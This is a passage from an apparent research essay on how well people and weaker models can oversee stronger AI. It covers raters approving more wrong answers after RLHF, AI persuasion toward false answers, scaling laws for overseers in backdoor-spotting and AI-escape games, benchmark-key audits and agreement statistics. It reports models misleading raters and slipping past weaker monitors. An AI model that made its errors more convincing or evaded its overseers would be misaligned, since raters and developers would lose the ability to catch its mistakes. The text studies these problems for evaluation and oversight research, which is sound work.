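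The corrected setup with the general reward used a newer model, Llama 3.1, which reasoned before answering. Both it and the reward model received the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the story cut again but the other changes kept, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text evidently prevented most of the learning, but the older model or its prompt must also have contributed to the original result.

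Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real raters can't read long documents for every judgment. This is a reasonable defence of a reward model that imitates hurried raters, but a less convincing reason to hide most of the story from the model answering the question.

Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. For programming, they found that the setup truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to a length that may have encouraged dense code, but they doubted that this explained most of the effect. The original ratings still show that people who had access to the story approved many more wrong answers from the trained model. The experiment shows that false approval can rise by 18 to 24 points with almost no change in how often the model is right, but it is much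 weaker evidence that well-run RLHF has this effect.

Even without these faults, the numbers would be hard to generalise. The models are small and long obsolete, and three minutes is very little time for stories as long as QuALITY's. The researchers also did not vary the skill of the raters, so we can't tell from the results whether better or worse raters would have been fooled as often.

### Human studies since then

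More recent studies support the idea that people approve many wrong answers when they can't check them, but are less clear about what makes this worse.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but generally not enough to solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. The third column below is calculated from the published figures in the other two.

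| Shown with the answer | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Rater accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues found that participants approved roughly half of the wrong answers, whatever reasoning or arguments they saw, so their approval was poor evidence of correctness. This finding is more secure than the paper's conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, which the figures only partly support. Seeing the full reasoning raised approval of correct answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by two. With 25 people per group, each judging four wrong answers, even the 11-point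 difference between one-sided and two-sided arguments could be chance. In an earlier study, *Evaluating language models for mathematics through interactions*, some people who doubted that they could solve a problem also rated a wrong solution as completely correct.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied whether people learn to distrust a bad source. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. Following the researchers' instructions, some assistants argued for the right answer every time and others for the wrong one.

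When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the unreliable assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%. True answers were easier to argue for only when the participant was already very confident. This is a problem for rating in domains without an answer key, because raters there have no feedback to learn from.

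Models can also mislead people more effectively than other people can. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), paid human persuaders who argued for wrong answers lowered quiz takers' accuracy by 7.8 points, to 62.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered it further. But this study and the one by Jones and colleagues both instructed the model to argue for the wrong answer, so they measure how much a model can mislead people when told to. Ordinary training may have quite different effects.

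None of these studies had the same people rate answers from increasingly capable models, so the evidence that better models' errors are harder to catch is stronger for AI judges than for people.

### Forecasting from the capability gap

If rater accuracy followed a predictable curve, a developer could plan for its decline. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, propose such a curve for weaker AI models that oversee stronger ones. They had pairs of models play games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent. From the results, each model received one score as an overseer and another as an opponent, on the Elo scale used in chess. If the overseer's score is E_o and the opponent's is E_p, the overseer wins with probability

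P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_p − E_o)/400)).

An overseer who is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers then relate these scores to general capability, which they measure by a model's score on Arena. They assume the relationship is a straight line with a plateau at each end. Below some level of capability, a model can't really play the game, so small improvements make no difference. Above that level, its score rises in a straight line until it plays as well as the game allows, and further capability adds nothing. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. Scores in a simple counting game followed this shape fairly well.

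They then fitted lines to four more realistic games:

| Game | The overseer's task | As models get more capable | Overseer's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify one hidden enemy among six players | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | Overseers improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Both sides improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
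| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Overseers improve, opponents hardly do | 9.4% |

The 400-point gap is in Arena scores. The success rates are calculated with intermediate steps allowed, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and assuming the best number of steps for each game. Every step has to succeed. The debate result is worse than it looks because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

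Human raters would in one way be easier to model than AI overseers, because their ability stays roughly constant and only the opponent's line matters. If opponents keep improving, the formula predicts that raters' success will fall along an S-shaped curve, levelling off if the opponents reach their upper plateau. Raters' success would not fall as models improved in tasks where the opponents' line is flat, such as debate.

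Engels and colleagues did not test people, but others could by putting people in the overseer's role against a range of models. They would need a measure of capability other than Arena scores, preferably tests with checkable answers. Arena scores come from users' votes, so a model may gain points by making its errors more convincing, and its score would then partly reflect the same kind of rater mistakes the study is meant to measure.

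The reason overseers lose also matters. In the game Backdoor Code, stronger opponents won more often because they wrote working backdoors more often. Those backdoors were no better hidden than the working backdoors of weaker models. A fall in overseers' success rate in this game is therefore not a sign that they are missing a larger share of working backdoors.

A bigger difficulty in forecasting false approval is that it depends on more than the model's capability. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, false approval rose sharply while correctness hardly moved, so a curve based on capability alone would have predicted almost no change. Any forecast would apply only to models with similar training and a similar style of answer, and to raters with the same tools. Giving raters a critic model that finds errors they missed, for instance, would change the curve. Forecasting when the model will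 judge answers better than its raters would also require a second curve, for the model's own judgments.

Small samples also make extrapolation unreliable. Suppose raters catch 70% of one model's errors and 60% of the errors of a model 100 points more capable. The formula then implies that they will catch only 30% after models gain about 280 more capability points. But if each figure is based on 100 wrong answers, the true change could be anything from a 3-percentage-point improvement to a 23-percentage-point drop. If it were the largest drop, raters would reach 30% after about 75 more capability points, and if it were an improvement, they never would. With 500 wrong answers per model, the range would narrow to a drop of between 4 and 16 percentage points, which is enough to establish a decline but still leaves its timing very uncertain.

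## Checking who is right when the model and the answer key disagree

Scoring raters against an answer key works only if the key is right. When a model knows a subject better than the people who wrote the key, some of its apparent mistakes are really theirs. A *disagreement audit* is a way to find out which ones. It goes like this:

1. The researcher has the model and the raters judge the same items and collects every item on which they differ. If there are no raters, the answer key takes their place.
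2. The researcher removes anything that shows which verdict came from whom, and shuffles the order.
3. Independent experts, or a mechanical check such as a calculation, decide which verdict is right. They can also conclude that both are wrong or that the question has no clear answer.
4. The researcher counts how many disagreements each side wins.

Step 2 matters because a supposedly official answer can sway whoever does the checking. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked seven AI models to look for errors in worked solutions to physics problems. For solutions that ended in a wrong answer, the models reported errors 66 percentage points less often when the prompt presented that answer as correct than when it presented the true one. For sound solutions, they reported errors 58 points more often when the prompt presented a different, wrong answer as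 correct, and they usually claimed to have found the mistake partway through the reasoning. Human experts may be less suggestible, but it seems unwise to rely on that.

### Why only the disagreements need adjudicating

Suppose that each item has two possible labels, such as true and false. Let s be the share of all items on which the model and the rater agree and are both right. Let d be the share on which they disagree, and w the share of those disagreements that the model wins. With only two labels, exactly one side is right whenever they disagree, so

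model accuracy = s + d·w

rater accuracy = s + d(1 − w).

Subtracting one from the other gives

model accuracy − rater accuracy = d(2w − 1).

Items on which the model and the answer key agree add the same amount to both accuracies, so they cancel out of the comparison. The experts therefore need to judge only the disagreements to establish which is more accurate, and the judging crossover is at w = 0.5.

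For example, a model and a rater label 1,000 statements and disagree on 200, so d = 0.2. Experts side with the model on 130 of the 200, so w = 0.65. The model is more accurate by 0.2 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 0.06, or six percentage points. This calculation doesn't measure how accurate either of them is. If they are both right on 700 of the 800 statements they agree on, the model's accuracy is 83% and the rater's is 77%. If they are both right on only 500, their accuracies are 63% and 57%.

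The formula can be checked against real data from Shi and colleagues' study of human and AI judges. Only the model was right on 15.5% of items, and only the raters were right on 12.7%, so d is 28.2% and w is 0.55. The formula therefore gives the model a lead of 2.8 points, which matches the gap in overall accuracy that the study measured. When a question has more than two possible answers, the model and the raters can give different wrong answers. The lead is then d times the difference between the share of disagreements where the model is right and the share where the raters are right.

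Adjudicators make mistakes too. If they pick the wrong side at a rate e, whichever side is right, the measured value of w moves towards one half:

measured w = 0.5 + (w − 0.5)(1 − 2e).

With e = 0.2, the 0.65 in the example becomes 0.59 and the six-point lead shrinks to 3.6 points. The crossover doesn't move, so careless adjudicators make the audit less sensitive but don't reverse its result, provided they judge enough disagreements to rule out chance. Adjudicators with the same training as the raters are more of a problem. If they share the rater's misconception on 40 of the 130 statements that the model got right, they will give the model only 90 wins out of 200, and the rater will appear to be better.

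The formula also works with an answer key in place of the rater. A model that scores 90% against a key and wins 60% of the disputed items is two percentage points more accurate than the key. Once a model is more accurate than the key, it loses more marks to the key's mistakes than to its own, and its score is no longer much use for measuring further progress.

### An audit of six physics benchmarks

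Physicists who use AI models in their work have reported more ability than benchmark scores would suggest. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, investigated by having physicists audit six benchmarks. They tested three models (GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and reviewers assigned apparent errors by GPT-5.6-Sol to three categories:

- *Model error*: the question and the key are sound, and the model's answer is wrong.
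- *Grader error*: the question, the key and the model's answer are all correct, but the automatic grader failed to recognise the answer.
- *Benchmark error*: the question or the key is defective, for instance because the key is wrong or the question omits a necessary assumption.

One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. Another question asked how long an electron took to reach a detector without giving a distance or a speed. The model answered that there was not enough information, while the key had 33 nanoseconds. In a third case, the key gave −√2 for a ratio that cannot be negative. The key's author had made an arithmetic error in the last line, and the model's answer of 2 − √2 was right.

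The scores below are GPT-5.6-Sol's average accuracy over repeated attempts. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions.

| | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Questions kept | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 87 of 100 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 74 of 100 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
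| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 82 of 100 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 116 of 202 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 | 49 of 50 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 | 54 of 70 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The first three benchmarks draw on published exercises and exams. The reviewers traced 148 of the 152 audited cases from these benchmarks to the benchmark or the grader, and four to the model. Experts wrote the questions for the other three benchmarks, which also had many faults.

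The other two models' scores also rose on every benchmark, to between 76% and 88% for Fable 5 and between 55% and 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The faults had also distorted comparisons between models. On PHYBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.6-Sol by 20 points before the correction, and both scored 90% after it.

These counts can't be converted into a value of w. In a grader error, the model's answer and the key don't differ on the physics. Benchmark errors include questions with a wrong key, where the model may well have been right, but also questions with no definite answer, where neither the model's answer nor the key could be correct.

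The audit was also not blind. For the first four benchmarks, the reviewers were physics PhD students who saw the key, the model's answer and a preliminary review written by an AI. Two students reviewed 196 of the 250 rejected answers and chose different categories for 56 of them, which a third reviewer settled. In 34 of those 56 cases, the students disagreed only about whether the benchmark or the grader was at fault. In the other 22, or 11% of the answers with two reviews, they disagreed about whether the model was at fault.

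### Keys that were wrong, and keys that were right

Experts can get the answer wrong even on problems they devised. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and programming tools, solved 49 of them in a single run. The researchers first thought it had failed several more, but when they consulted the physicists, they learned that the physicists' own solutions contained subtle errors. After these were corrected, the model's answer was right in each of those cases.

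When physicists concede their own mistakes, that is persuasive evidence that the model was right. However, this check began with answers that didn't match, and some of the physicists had used AI tools to solve their problems. An error shared by the physicist and the model would probably have gone unnoticed. Chandra and colleagues suggest that some models may now surpass the best human researchers at concrete calculations. They don't extend this claim to physics research as a whole, and they found models poor at choosing interesting problems.

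Faulty keys are common in other tests too. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Ansari and colleagues found a much higher rate of flawed questions in the same exam, 86 out of 202, probably because they counted ambiguous questions. The two teams also selected their questions differently.

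Older and easier benchmarks have the same problem to varying degrees. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave several models questions from 15 such benchmarks and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong keys, removed badly written questions and called the cleaned versions "platinum" benchmarks. In SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems, they removed 27 of 300 questions and corrected three answers, which eliminated 77% of the models' apparent errors. But faulty questions accounted for only 10% of errors on a test of what pronouns refer to and 5% on high-school mathematics, and the rest were the models' own mistakes.

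In other domains, the key is usually right when the two disagree. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) covers cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models gave the same answer and the key had a different one. An AI verifier, with human checks on a sample, found the key wrong in 238 of 998 cases and right in 653. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) attributes 10 of 35 disputed labels from OpenAI's o3-mini, and 13 of 31 from GPT-4o, to errors by the human annotators. The models were wrong in most of the other cases, so the annotators were still right more often than the models.

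The argument study cautions that annotators may also have made mistakes where the models agreed with them. These shared mistakes affect the models' scores but not whether the models have overtaken the annotators, because each one lowers both accuracies by the same amount.

### What an audit of rejected answers misses

Many audits check only the answers that the key marks as wrong, so they can raise a model's score but never lower it. Suppose a model matches the key on 800 of 1,000 items, and experts judge it correct on 130 of the other 200. Its corrected score is 93%. But if the model and the key are both wrong on 100 of the 800 matching items, the model's true accuracy is 83%.

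Medical statisticians call this procedure *discrepant resolution*. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) describes it as the traditional way to evaluate a new diagnostic test when the established test was itself imperfect. Researchers re-examined only the specimens on which the two tests disagreed. The US Food and Drug Administration now treats this as bad practice, and its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* has an appendix on the problems it causes.

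Shared mistakes are probably common among models. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), a study of questions about images, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 26% expected if their errors were unrelated. So when several models unanimously contradict an answer key, there is good reason to have a person check the question, but the key isn't necessarily wrong.

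A model can also share an answer key's mistakes because it was trained on the key. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that models are more likely to pass vaguely specified programming tasks if those tasks were in their training data. A solution can also reach the correct final answer through faulty reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues examined 154 solutions with correct answers and found genuine reasoning errors in 24, all of which an audit that compares only final answers would miss.

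Removing flawed questions also favours the model if the researcher looks for flaws only where it failed, because flawed questions on which it happened to match the key stay in the test. In the physics audit, 359 questions remained across the first four benchmarks. GPT-5.6-Sol had given an accepted answer to 252 of them, and the reviewers had judged its answer correct on another 95. It had got only the other 12 wrong, so it was almost bound to score well on the cleaned tests.

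This selection can't explain the whole improvement. Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose answers played no part in choosing the questions, scored 85% to 91% on the three cleaned public-source tests. The results for CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, are more convincing. Experts reviewed all 50 of its questions regardless of how the model had answered, with instructions to outline their own approach before reading the key. They repaired 29 questions and dropped one. The score rose by 26 points under the same grading method. A repair may make a question easier, but the reviewers said they added only what was needed to make the answer definite.

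Reviewers also checked 56 of the 70 questions in CritPt, all the ones they had the expertise for. They had no access to the official solutions, so they worked out their own. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% against the reviewers' solutions before anyone repaired a question. Most of its apparent failure therefore came from the benchmark's grading, or perhaps from the 14 questions that nobody reviewed.

A *two-sided audit* also checks a random sample of the items on which the model and the key agree. In the example above, suppose that experts check 100 of the 800 matching answers and find 12 wrong. The researcher can then estimate about 96 shared mistakes among the 800 and lower the model's estimated accuracy from 93% to roughly 83%. Mixing these items with the disputed ones also keeps the experts from assuming that every item has an error. The researcher can repair or remove any flawed questions they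 find, whether or not the model's answers matched the key.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an audit close to this design, comparing an AI judge called JEV with GPT-6 Astra. People who had not seen the existing labels adjudicated every item on which at least one judge disagreed with those labels, along with a control sample on which both judges agreed with them. On two of the tasks, the new verdicts moved the comparison in GPT-6's favour by 1.7 and 3.3 points, because errors in the labels had been hiding part of its advantage.

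### What can settle a disagreement

An audit is only as good as whatever decides the disputed cases. The main options fail in different ways:

| Source of ground truth | Where it applies | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Program tests | Code | Strict tests reject correct programs, and thin tests pass incomplete ones |
| Proof checkers | Mathematics written in a formal language | The formal statement may not be the intended one, or the checker may have a bug |
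| Later events | Forecasts and some diagnoses | The answer comes late, depends partly on luck, and may change because someone acted on the prediction |
| Expert consensus | Almost everything else | Experts can share a mistake or apply different standards |

The tests used to grade programs can contain mistakes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mentioned, so correct programs fail. Others barely check the requested feature, so incomplete programs pass. Engineers considered tests that check too little the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, while an audit by AI agents put the figure at 4.1%. An audit of failed programs alone would be unlikely to find this second kind of fault. Developers also use program tests as rewards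 in training, where faulty tests would teach a model the wrong behavior.

Later events don't depend on anyone's opinion, but a single event is weak evidence. A forecaster who correctly puts the chance of rain at 90% will see a dry day one time in ten, so comparing a model with its raters takes many forecasts. In medicine, a model's warning may also look like a false alarm if a doctor acts on it and the patient stays well.

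Expert consensus covers the widest range of questions, but its verdict depends heavily on who the experts are and how strict they are. The same is true when AI models take the experts' place. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), three AI models re-judged human preference labels from HH-RLHF, a public dataset. One judged 191 labels wrong. At least two agreed on 118, and all three agreed on only 38. An AI adjudicator may also share the preferences and blind spots of the model being audited, in which case it would decide too many disagreements in that model's favor.

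Combining different kinds of check can help. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of factual errors in medical answers, had medical experts adjudicate some disputes and also compared the answers with authoritative publications. Checking publications can reveal that an expert's belief is outdated, and an expert may recognise when published advice doesn't suit the case.

### A machine check in place of a reader

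Mathematics has the most reliable mechanical check. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer generally does the checking because there are so many steps.

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines in Lean, a language for formal proofs, which is far more than a referee could read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct on four grounds:

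1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had carefully vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people confirmed this.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Each step of the proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

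Only the first of these required people to understand any mathematics, and they had to understand only the statement, not the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker took under 28 minutes to check the whole proof. Understanding the proof takes people longer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to a readable account of the argument that was already 265 pages long two days after the announcement and still relied on 13 hypotheses it did not prove.

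The checks in steps 3 and 4 guard against real failures. In July 2026, a release note from Lean (2026) disclosed a bug that let a malicious program make Lean's core checker accept a proof of any statement. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a spike of such bugs that year, as AI models had become very good at finding them. He responded by building one of the checkers later used on the Riemann proof. This checker comes with a proof that it can never accept a false proof.

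Mistakes in the statement are harder to guard against, because a checker can't detect whether the statement matches what its users meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to which no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A valid proof can also prove less than its readers assume. OpenAI released 290 mathematical papers with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

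Even where a machine can check every step, people still have to judge whether it checked the right claim, and they may be unable or unwilling to do so. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated briefly using definitions already in Mathlib. But the classification of finite simple groups, another theorem with a recent formal proof, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions.

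## Estimating accuracy from agreement when there is no answer key

An audit needs a person or a mechanical check to decide who is right. In some domains nobody can do that reliably, or the experts who could are too expensive. Researchers can still get some evidence about accuracy from how often raters agree with one another and with the model. Accurate raters agree often because they tend to give the same correct answer, while careless raters agree little more often than they would by chance. So if people agree with a model more than they agree with each other, the model may be more accurate than they are.

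Estimating accuracy from agreement depends on assumptions about how raters make mistakes. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves that without such assumptions, the same pattern of agreement can fit any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

### Working out accuracy from three raters

Suppose that two raters label statements as true or false. Half of the statements are true, each rater errs equally often on true and false ones, and the raters' mistakes are independent, so one rater's error on a statement makes the other no more likely to get it wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. Their rate of agreement is therefore

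A = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

which rearranges to

2A − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

A rater's *edge* is 2p − 1, which is 0 for someone who tosses a coin and 1 for someone who is never wrong. Under these conditions the raters would agree on half of the statements by chance, so 2A − 1 is also their kappa. The kappa between two raters is therefore the product of their edges.

Two raters give one equation with two unknowns, which isn't enough. A third rater, who can be the model, adds one unknown and two equations. Suppose that two people agree with each other on 68% of statements and each agrees with the model on 74%. Then

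person 1's edge × person 2's edge = 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36

each person's edge × model's edge = 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48.

The two people must have the same edge, because each person's edge multiplied by the model's gives 0.48. The product of the two people's edges is 0.36, so each person's edge is 0.6, and the model's is 0.48 / 0.6 = 0.8. The people are therefore 80% accurate and the model is 90% accurate, so the model has passed the judging crossover. This calculation did not require an answer key.

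We can find the crossover without solving for the accuracies. Under the same assumptions, the model is more accurate than person 2 exactly when person 1 agrees with the model more often than with person 2.

The estimates need a lot of data. The model's estimated accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points with 100 statements and about 3 with 1,000. The equations also have a second solution, in which all the edges are negative and the accuracies are 20%, 20% and 10%. Researchers rule this out by assuming that raters do better than chance. This assumption is usually safe, but not for questions on which most people believe the wrong answer.

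### Dawid and Skene's method

Real labels seldom meet these conditions. There may be five categories instead of two, and raters may miss a rare disease more often than they wrongly diagnose it. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that handles both problems. It gives each rater a table of error rates, which records how often the rater assigns each label to items of each true type. Nobody knows the true types, so the method alternates between estimating them and estimating the tables:

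1. Start with a guess at the true label of each item, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct. Calculate how common each label is and fill in each rater's table.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each label for every item. Votes from raters who seem more accurate now count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

In step 3, if both people from the example above call a statement true and the model calls it false, the odds that it is true are (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.1 / 0.9), or 16 to 9, which is a probability of 64%. The two people together outweigh the more accurate model, but one of them alone would not.

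The extra flexibility of the Dawid-Skene method requires more raters. Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IFRS Compliance Verification*, had three AI models judge whether passages from financial statements complied with accounting rules. Human analysts then labelled 8,837 cases on which the models disagreed. Dawid-Skene matched 64.1% of the human labels, the same as a majority vote, while the best single model matched 73.7%. The researchers explain that three raters are too few to estimate a whole table of error rates for each. A simpler method with a single reliability figure per rater reached 74.8%. The test left out every item on which the models agreed, leaving the hardest cases for any kind of vote, so Dawid-Skene would probably do better on a full set of items.

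GPT-4.1 was a large part of the problem. It answered "not complied" in 95.5% of these cases and matched only 18.3% of the human labels, but the method could not detect how inaccurate the model was.

### When raters share mistakes

Dawid and Skene's method still assumes that raters make mistakes independently once the true label is fixed, which probably isn't true of models trained on similar data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often gave the same answer when both were wrong, and that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. One pair, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

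Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates e₁ and e₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate is

e₁e₂ + ρ × √(e₁(1 − e₁)) × √(e₂(1 − e₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared mistakes. Judges with error rates of 10% and 5% would both accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors were independent, and 5% if the worse judge made every error the better judge made.

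Shared mistakes make raters look more accurate than they are. Suppose three models are each 70% accurate. If their errors were independent, any two would agree 58% of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written verdicts on false claims, they would agree 68.5% of the time. Someone who put that figure into the identity would conclude that each model was 80% accurate.

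Choosing models from different developers helps only modestly. In one comparison by Gorbett and colleagues, pairs from different model families had an error correlation of 0.26, against 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, because it also depends on how accurate each model is. Adding more models also has limits. The paper cites a panel of nine leading AI judges that provided about as much information as two independent votes.

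Mistakes that the model shares with people are worse for finding a crossover. Suppose every statement has a popular answer, which each person gives 80% of the time, independently, and the model always gives. Two people will agree 68% of the time, and each will agree with the model 80% of the time, so the identity gives an accuracy of 80% for the people and 100% for the model. These figures are actually their rates of agreement with the popular answer. If the popular answer is right on 60% of statements, the model is 60% accurate and the people are 56% accurate. If it is right on only 40%, the people are more accurate, at 44% to the model's 40%. The agreement data would be the same however often the popular answer is right.

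This is a realistic worry for language models, which learn from what people write and then from what raters approve.

### Two patterns of agreement

Two projects have measured agreement among several people and several models at once.

*ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025), a project to organise web pages for training models, had six people label 1,150 documents by subject, type, depth of reasoning and education level. A different group of three labelled each half of the documents, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 labelled all of them.

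*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) studied whether later astronomy papers had answered a research question, partly addressed it, posed it without answering it, or ignored it. Two human raters (a professional annotation team and a non-expert) and five models judged 90 items.

| Kappa between | Essential-Web | Astronomy |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.38 to 0.54 | 0.17 |
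| A person and a model | 0.48 to 0.74 | −0.03 to 0.26 |
| Two models | 0.81 | 0.20 to 0.71 |

In Essential-Web, each of the six people agreed more with both models than with either of the other people in their group. By the shortcut above, this suggests that both models labelled the documents more accurately than any of the six.

The models' high agreement with each other could be a sign of shared mistakes, but a fourth rater makes it possible to check. If kappas are products of edges, then

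kappa between the models = (kappa of person 1 with model 1 × kappa of person 2 with model 2) / kappa between the people.

Averaged over the possible pairings, the predicted kappa between the models is 0.91 in one group and 0.86 in the other. The measured kappa was 0.81, slightly lower than the models' agreement with people would suggest, which is evidence against the models sharing large mistakes that people don't make. The check is rough because there were many labels, annotators could give two of them, and any overlap counted as agreement. It also can't detect mistakes that the models share with people, so the models may partly have been better at giving the popular answer. Still, a judging crossover is the most natural explanation for sorting web pages, because there is little reason to expect most people to be wrong in the same way.

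The astronomy figures look quite different. The two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, but each had only 0.21 with the professional team and 0.02 with the non-expert. The same formula predicts a kappa between the models of 0.02 × 0.21 / 0.17, or about 0.02. The other 0.58 came from something the models had in common and the people mostly lacked.

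High agreement between models may come from a shared habit. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo had the highest kappa, 0.71, but Mao found that they almost never used the label "answered" (2 and 4 times out of 90, compared with 25 for GPT-4.1). They agreed largely because both had reduced a four-way choice to a two-way one. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used all four labels, so they must have agreed for another reason, such as interpreting vague instructions similarly. Both models could also be right while the two people were close to guessing. The people would then have almost no agreement with each other, somewhat less than the 0.17 they had, but 90 items are too few to rule this out.

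Even taken at face value, these figures don't show that the models surpassed both human raters. The professional team agreed with every model at least as much as with the non-expert, which favours the models over the non-expert. But the non-expert agreed with the professional team more than with any model, which favours the professional team over the models. Mao blames the disagreement on the labels, which careful readers applied differently. A developer who had compared the models only with each other would have reported a kappa of about 0.6, more than three times the kappa between the two human raters.

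### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

Some tests compare a model with typical people without estimating its accuracy. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, do this with two bounds. The average annotator's accuracy is at most the square root of the average agreement between annotators, counting each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves. The model's accuracy is at least its rate of agreement with the annotators' combined label. If the model's lower bound is above the annotators' upper bound, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

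Suppose that nine people are each 80% accurate and make independent mistakes, so any two agree 68% of the time. The upper bound on their average accuracy is 84.6%. Their majority vote is right 98% of the time, and a model that is 90% accurate will agree with it on 88.4% of items. The model passes because this agreement rate is about four points above the upper bound.

Mistakes that the annotators share only raise their upper bound, which makes the test harder to pass. The test's weak point is the model's lower bound, which holds only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one when the combined human label is wrong. A model that copies popular mistakes breaks this condition and passes easily. Even a model that does beat the average annotator may still be less accurate than the best one.

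Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items:

1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, calculate what share of the remaining annotators gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as the person set aside.
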